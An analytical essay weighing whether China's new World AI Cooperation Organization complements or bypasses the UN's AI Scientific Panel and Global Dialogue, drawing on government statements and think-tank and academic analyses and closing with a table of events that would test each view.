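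The American objection would also apply to WAICO, so the United States' absence from WAICO is poor evidence that the organization threatens the UN. In its votes and public statements, the United States has opposed the UN bodies more directly than China has. It voted against the list of Scientific Panel members, while China supported creating both bodies before the General Assembly had agreed on them.

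The EU has strongly supported the UN process. In the EU statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission called the first Dialogue "a unique moment" because all UN members could discuss AI governance together. He stressed that companies, researchers and civil society must take part, and that the Scientific Panel must work free of outside pressure. He did not mention WAICO.

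WAICO falls short of both EU priorities, since it has no independent scientific panel and its treaty gives groups other than governments little role. This may help explain why the EU has stayed out, but the EU gave no reason in its Geneva statement. The EU does work outside the UN. For example, it joined Pax Silica in June 2026.

India also hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where leaders planned to issue a statement on how to handle the technology, and took part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country. It is not among the known signatories of the WAICO Agreement, but that alone does not show whether it opposes the organization.

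Attention could also move from the UN to forums that have nothing to do with China. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that the United Kingdom would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards, Borenstein and Peltz report. If ministers pay less attention to the Dialogue next year, WAICO will be only one possible cause.

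### The limits of statements and early conduct

Official statements show the position a government wants on record. China loses little by calling the UN the main channel while the UN bodies make no binding decisions and WAICO has not begun work. The statement would be more informative if China kept to it when other governments at the UN favoured rules that China opposed.

Less than five months have passed since the signing, and WAICO has not yet trained anyone or adopted a position. The evidence so far therefore concerns what China and other governments have done. China's response to the proposed Global Fund for AI could provide an early test, as could any joint position that WAICO's members take to the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

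## Whether analysts see WAICO as complementing or bypassing the UN

Analysts outside China mostly expect WAICO to extend Chinese influence over AI rules, but few argue that it will replace the UN. They disagree more about whether it will coordinate its members' positions before UN talks, write binding rules, or mainly provide training and technology. Some of these judgments predate the signing on 16 July 2026, and none of the analysts has seen WAICO at work.

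### Coordinating positions for the UN

Eight weeks before the signing, Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that WAICO would "likely complement" China's efforts at the UN. China would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance, then use that consensus to coordinate positions at the UN. Basu expects this to serve a Chinese aim of entrenching state control over AI at the expense of individual liberties.

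The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published the essay in a series on democracy and technology. Basu is a doctoral candidate at Leiden University and a human rights consultant for the UN Development Programme.

In his forecast, WAICO would partly support the UN and partly bypass it. Governments would still adopt texts at the UN, and WAICO's members would have a reason to take part. But much of the bargaining would move to Shanghai, where non-members have no vote and civil society has little role. WAICO would complement China's diplomacy, but not necessarily the UN.

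Governments often coordinate in this way. At the first Global Dialogue, the EU made a joint statement, as did the Group of 77 and China. WAICO's founding members are too few to pass a General Assembly resolution, but they could delay a text that needs general agreement, such as the common understandings planned for 2027.

WAICO's members seem unlikely to stay united. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, examines a similar plan for BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. Jiang urges BRICS to take a single position at the UN and in bodies that set technical standards, but also reports that its members have different AI strategies and laws, depend on Western technology to different degrees, and view the UN differently.

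WAICO would have many of the same disagreements. At least seven BRICS members have signed the WAICO Agreement, including Ethiopia, which China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists among the founders. Basu also expects limits to China's influence, noting that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance did not fully win developing countries over to a state-controlled model, and that many of them value human rights safeguards.

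### Filling the gap in binding rules

Magliveras, writing in August 2026 after the signing, argues that AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it. He finds that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing an AI treaty. He describes the UN as "in tatters" and expects newcomers to try to "usurp" its role. He is an academic lawyer with no stated tie to WAICO or the UN.

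Magliveras is right about the gap, but WAICO will fill it only if its members agree to be bound. Binding commitments on AI are hard to obtain outside the UN too. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, concluded an AI convention in September 2024, but by Magliveras's count, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

WAICO's rules would also have limited reach because the United States, which has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, has not joined. Members could regulate American AI systems sold in their own markets but could not oversee how American companies develop them at home.

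Magliveras's idea that the Scientific Panel could draw on WAICO's work to draft a legal instrument would require a different kind of panel. The current Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs declined to make recommendations because doing so would politicize its work on evidence. The Panel's members also serve as individuals, so they cannot negotiate on behalf of governments.

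WAICO could have a more modest influence on the Panel, which plans a short report on how well different instruments of AI governance work. If WAICO's members adopted common safety standards and researchers studied the results, the Panel could include those studies in its assessments. If the members wanted a treaty, they could propose a text to the General Assembly themselves, which would be close to what Basu predicts.

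Jianyun Huang, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a more ambitious plan in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Huang wants WAICO to set binding standards for high-risk AI, monitor compliance and help settle disputes. Huang's main model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. States would first agree on a general convention and then add more demanding protocols as consensus grew. A civil society council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice.

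Huang's post appeared eight days after the signing but treats WAICO's form as an open question. The known provisions of the signed Agreement include no inspections or civil society council. The post is a proposal for what WAICO should become, and offers little evidence of what its founders intend. The current UN bodies do none of the work Huang proposes for WAICO, so WAICO would hardly duplicate them. But under the proposal, WAICO would become the main place for writing international AI law, a role the UN might otherwise take on later.

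### Providing practical help

Chinese scholars at Fudan University make a general case for combining a central UN with smaller groups. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report for the July 2026 Shanghai conference, Yao (2026) argues that the UN should remain the main channel but that limited resources, slow implementation and disagreements among major powers hold it back. Yao adds that smaller and regional groups can be "agile complements" because they have fewer participants with more closely aligned interests. The report covers the Geneva Dialogue but describes WAICO as a proposal, so Yao's team probably finished it just before the signing.

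Yao's examples of such groups include BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Yao describes WAICO separately, as a cooperation platform for the global South. The argument also fits WAICO less well as it grows, because with 38 founding members and plans for more, it may lose the speed that makes a small group useful.

Two articles in the June 2026 issue of a Fudan journal, *Global AI Innovative Governance*, support a similar division of work. Li Yan, of a state-linked research institute in Beijing, recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms". Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu argue that the UN has an irreplaceable coordinating role despite its complex procedures. Both articles came out before the signing and discuss AI governance in general, so they support WAICO only indirectly.

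Fudan's researchers have a stake in WAICO. The centre behind both reports and the journal acknowledges strong support from the Shanghai city government, and Shanghai is WAICO's host city.

Critics could object that WAICO would duplicate training that UN agencies already provide. Yao would answer that the UN lacks the resources to meet the need, but this answer works only if WAICO brings new money. Yao reports that BRICS leaders rejected duplication in AI governance in their 2025 declaration, so the BRICS members that joined WAICO have a stated reason to avoid duplicating UN work.

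At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary the London think tank published after the signing, reports that China plans to offer the training through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and BRICS. China could therefore keep this promise without using WAICO or the UN.

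China already shares AI technology without WAICO. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that it had built capacity abroad more through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. Yao gives an example that supports this view. A Ugandan team used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages.

That access may not last. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed whether to let foreign users download the weights of models from Alibaba and other companies. Weights are the files needed to run and adapt a model. WAICO would add clear value if it guaranteed its members continued access.

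Practical help can also influence rules. Yao counts helping countries write AI laws and set up regulators as capacity-building. Basu warns that Chinese models, wherever they are used, might censor content about rights such as the right to protest. A government that relied on Chinese models and legal advice might settle much of its AI policy before any discussion at the UN.

On the question of Chinese control, Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". Huang replies that an intergovernmental organization based on the equality of states gives countries in the global South leverage. Equal votes would help smaller members resist a Council decision, but would not make them less dependent on Chinese technology.

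Magliveras cites a Russian analysis from 18 July, two days after the signing, in which A. Sytnik suggests that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS and its 2025 statement on AI, with China in the lead because of its technological strength. Sytnik wrote for the BRICS Expert Council–Russia, which Russia's foreign and finance ministries initiated. Russia is a founding member of WAICO, so the Council has an interest in presenting BRICS as influential.

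If WAICO did grow out of BRICS, that would be a modest sign of support for the UN, because the BRICS declaration says the UN should remain central to AI governance. But most of WAICO's signatories are outside BRICS and did not adopt that declaration. WAICO could also duplicate BRICS. Jiang proposes a BRICS platform to match supply and demand for computing power, which is close to WAICO's function of matching supply and demand for AI.

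### Competing with the UN

Analysts who describe WAICO as a rival usually mean a rival to the United States or the West. Chatham House argues that China wants to use WAICO to draft rules and set norms with support from the global South, and compares this strategy with that of the United States, but does not discuss the UN. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative to Western AI Standards* (2026), published nine days after the signing, also contrasts China with the West in its title. Ukraine is at war with Russia, which helped found WAICO, so the service has reason to be wary of the organization.

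Tanner and colleagues write that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". They do not say whether they mean an alternative to the UN, Western groups or both. Several participants in their discussion, held a week after the signing, worried that WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica initiative would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Brookings discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which compete with Chinese AI companies, and says that donations do not influence its findings.

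China Economic Review, summarizing a Caixin report, comes closer to describing a bypass when it calls WAICO part of "a push to shape global technology governance outside the United Nations system". WAICO is legally independent, but that does not show that China wants to weaken the UN.

A change in China's position is better evidence for the rival view. According to Yao, China's 2023 AI initiative supported an international AI governance institution "under the UN framework". China later proposed WAICO as an independent organization. By then the UN had committed to creating its own panel and dialogue, so China may have thought its earlier request was being met. But China could still have asked the General Assembly to create a third body for capacity-building.

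WAICO might also compete with the UN even without making binding decisions. Feng and Zhang argue that technical standards affect how developers design algorithms and handle data, so organizations that set standards help make the rules. WAICO has a mandate to align its members' standards. If its members developed their own standards instead of working through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, the ITU could lose influence sooner than the Global Dialogue would.

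Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that WAICO was so significant. They described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. That understates African participation, since about a third of the original signatories were African and three more African states signed a week after the discussion.

The signatories' commitment is harder to judge. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) shows that Brunei and Togo sent ministers to the signing on 31 July, while diplomats represented Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

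WAICO's supporters can reply that any state may apply to join. Chatham House, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, reports that Beijing plans to expand membership greatly, mostly in the global South. But Magliveras thinks some states will never want to join, such as EU members, which already have their own AI law. Without them, WAICO cannot match the UN's universal membership.

The UN could also try to connect WAICO to its own work. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), also written after the signing, discusses a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan from the Geneva meeting to link existing AI governance initiatives. The think tank argues that the UN cannot use this plan to compete with WAICO or Pax Silica, but can help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica has proposed a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which could include shared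 terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents.

A participant in the Brookings discussion similarly compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra. WAICO could fit into such a system if it used the shared terms and reporting methods. Chatham House warns that handling the plan poorly could deepen fragmentation.

### Events that would test these views

The UN meetings planned for 2027 will provide early tests.

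| View of WAICO | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It coordinates positions for the UN | Members propose a joint text for the common understandings | Members openly disagree on the main issues in those talks |
| It fills the gap in binding rules | The Council adopts rules that members must put into national law | WAICO issues only voluntary guidance, or the UN starts its own treaty talks |
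| It provides practical help | WAICO funds training or computing that no UN agency offers | WAICO relabels existing Chinese courses, or members cut their support for UN programmes |
| It competes with the UN | Members send ministers to WAICO but junior officials to the Dialogue, or oppose renewing the UN bodies | Members help renew the UN bodies, and WAICO seeks a formal link with the UN |

A joint text would support Basu's forecast, but would not by itself show whether WAICO was helping or weakening the UN. If members accepted changes to the text in New York, they would be treating the UN as the place to settle the matter, but if they refused all changes, WAICO would have become the real decision-maker.

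### The limits of early expert opinion

Some of these judgments are already out of date. In May, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. Two months later, 28 other states, most of them developing countries, signed the WAICO Agreement with China. This does not disprove his forecast about coordination at the UN.

Magliveras cites Basu for the suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions and adds that this "remains to be seen", so his article does not independently support Basu's forecast. The Brookings participants are anonymous, so readers cannot check their expertise or interests.

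The analysts' explanations of how WAICO could affect the UN are more useful than their predictions of what it will do. Observers can use Basu's account of coordinated positions, for example, to decide what to look for at the UN in New York, whatever China's intentions are. Predictions about those intentions are weaker evidence because WAICO has no budget or voting record to check them against.
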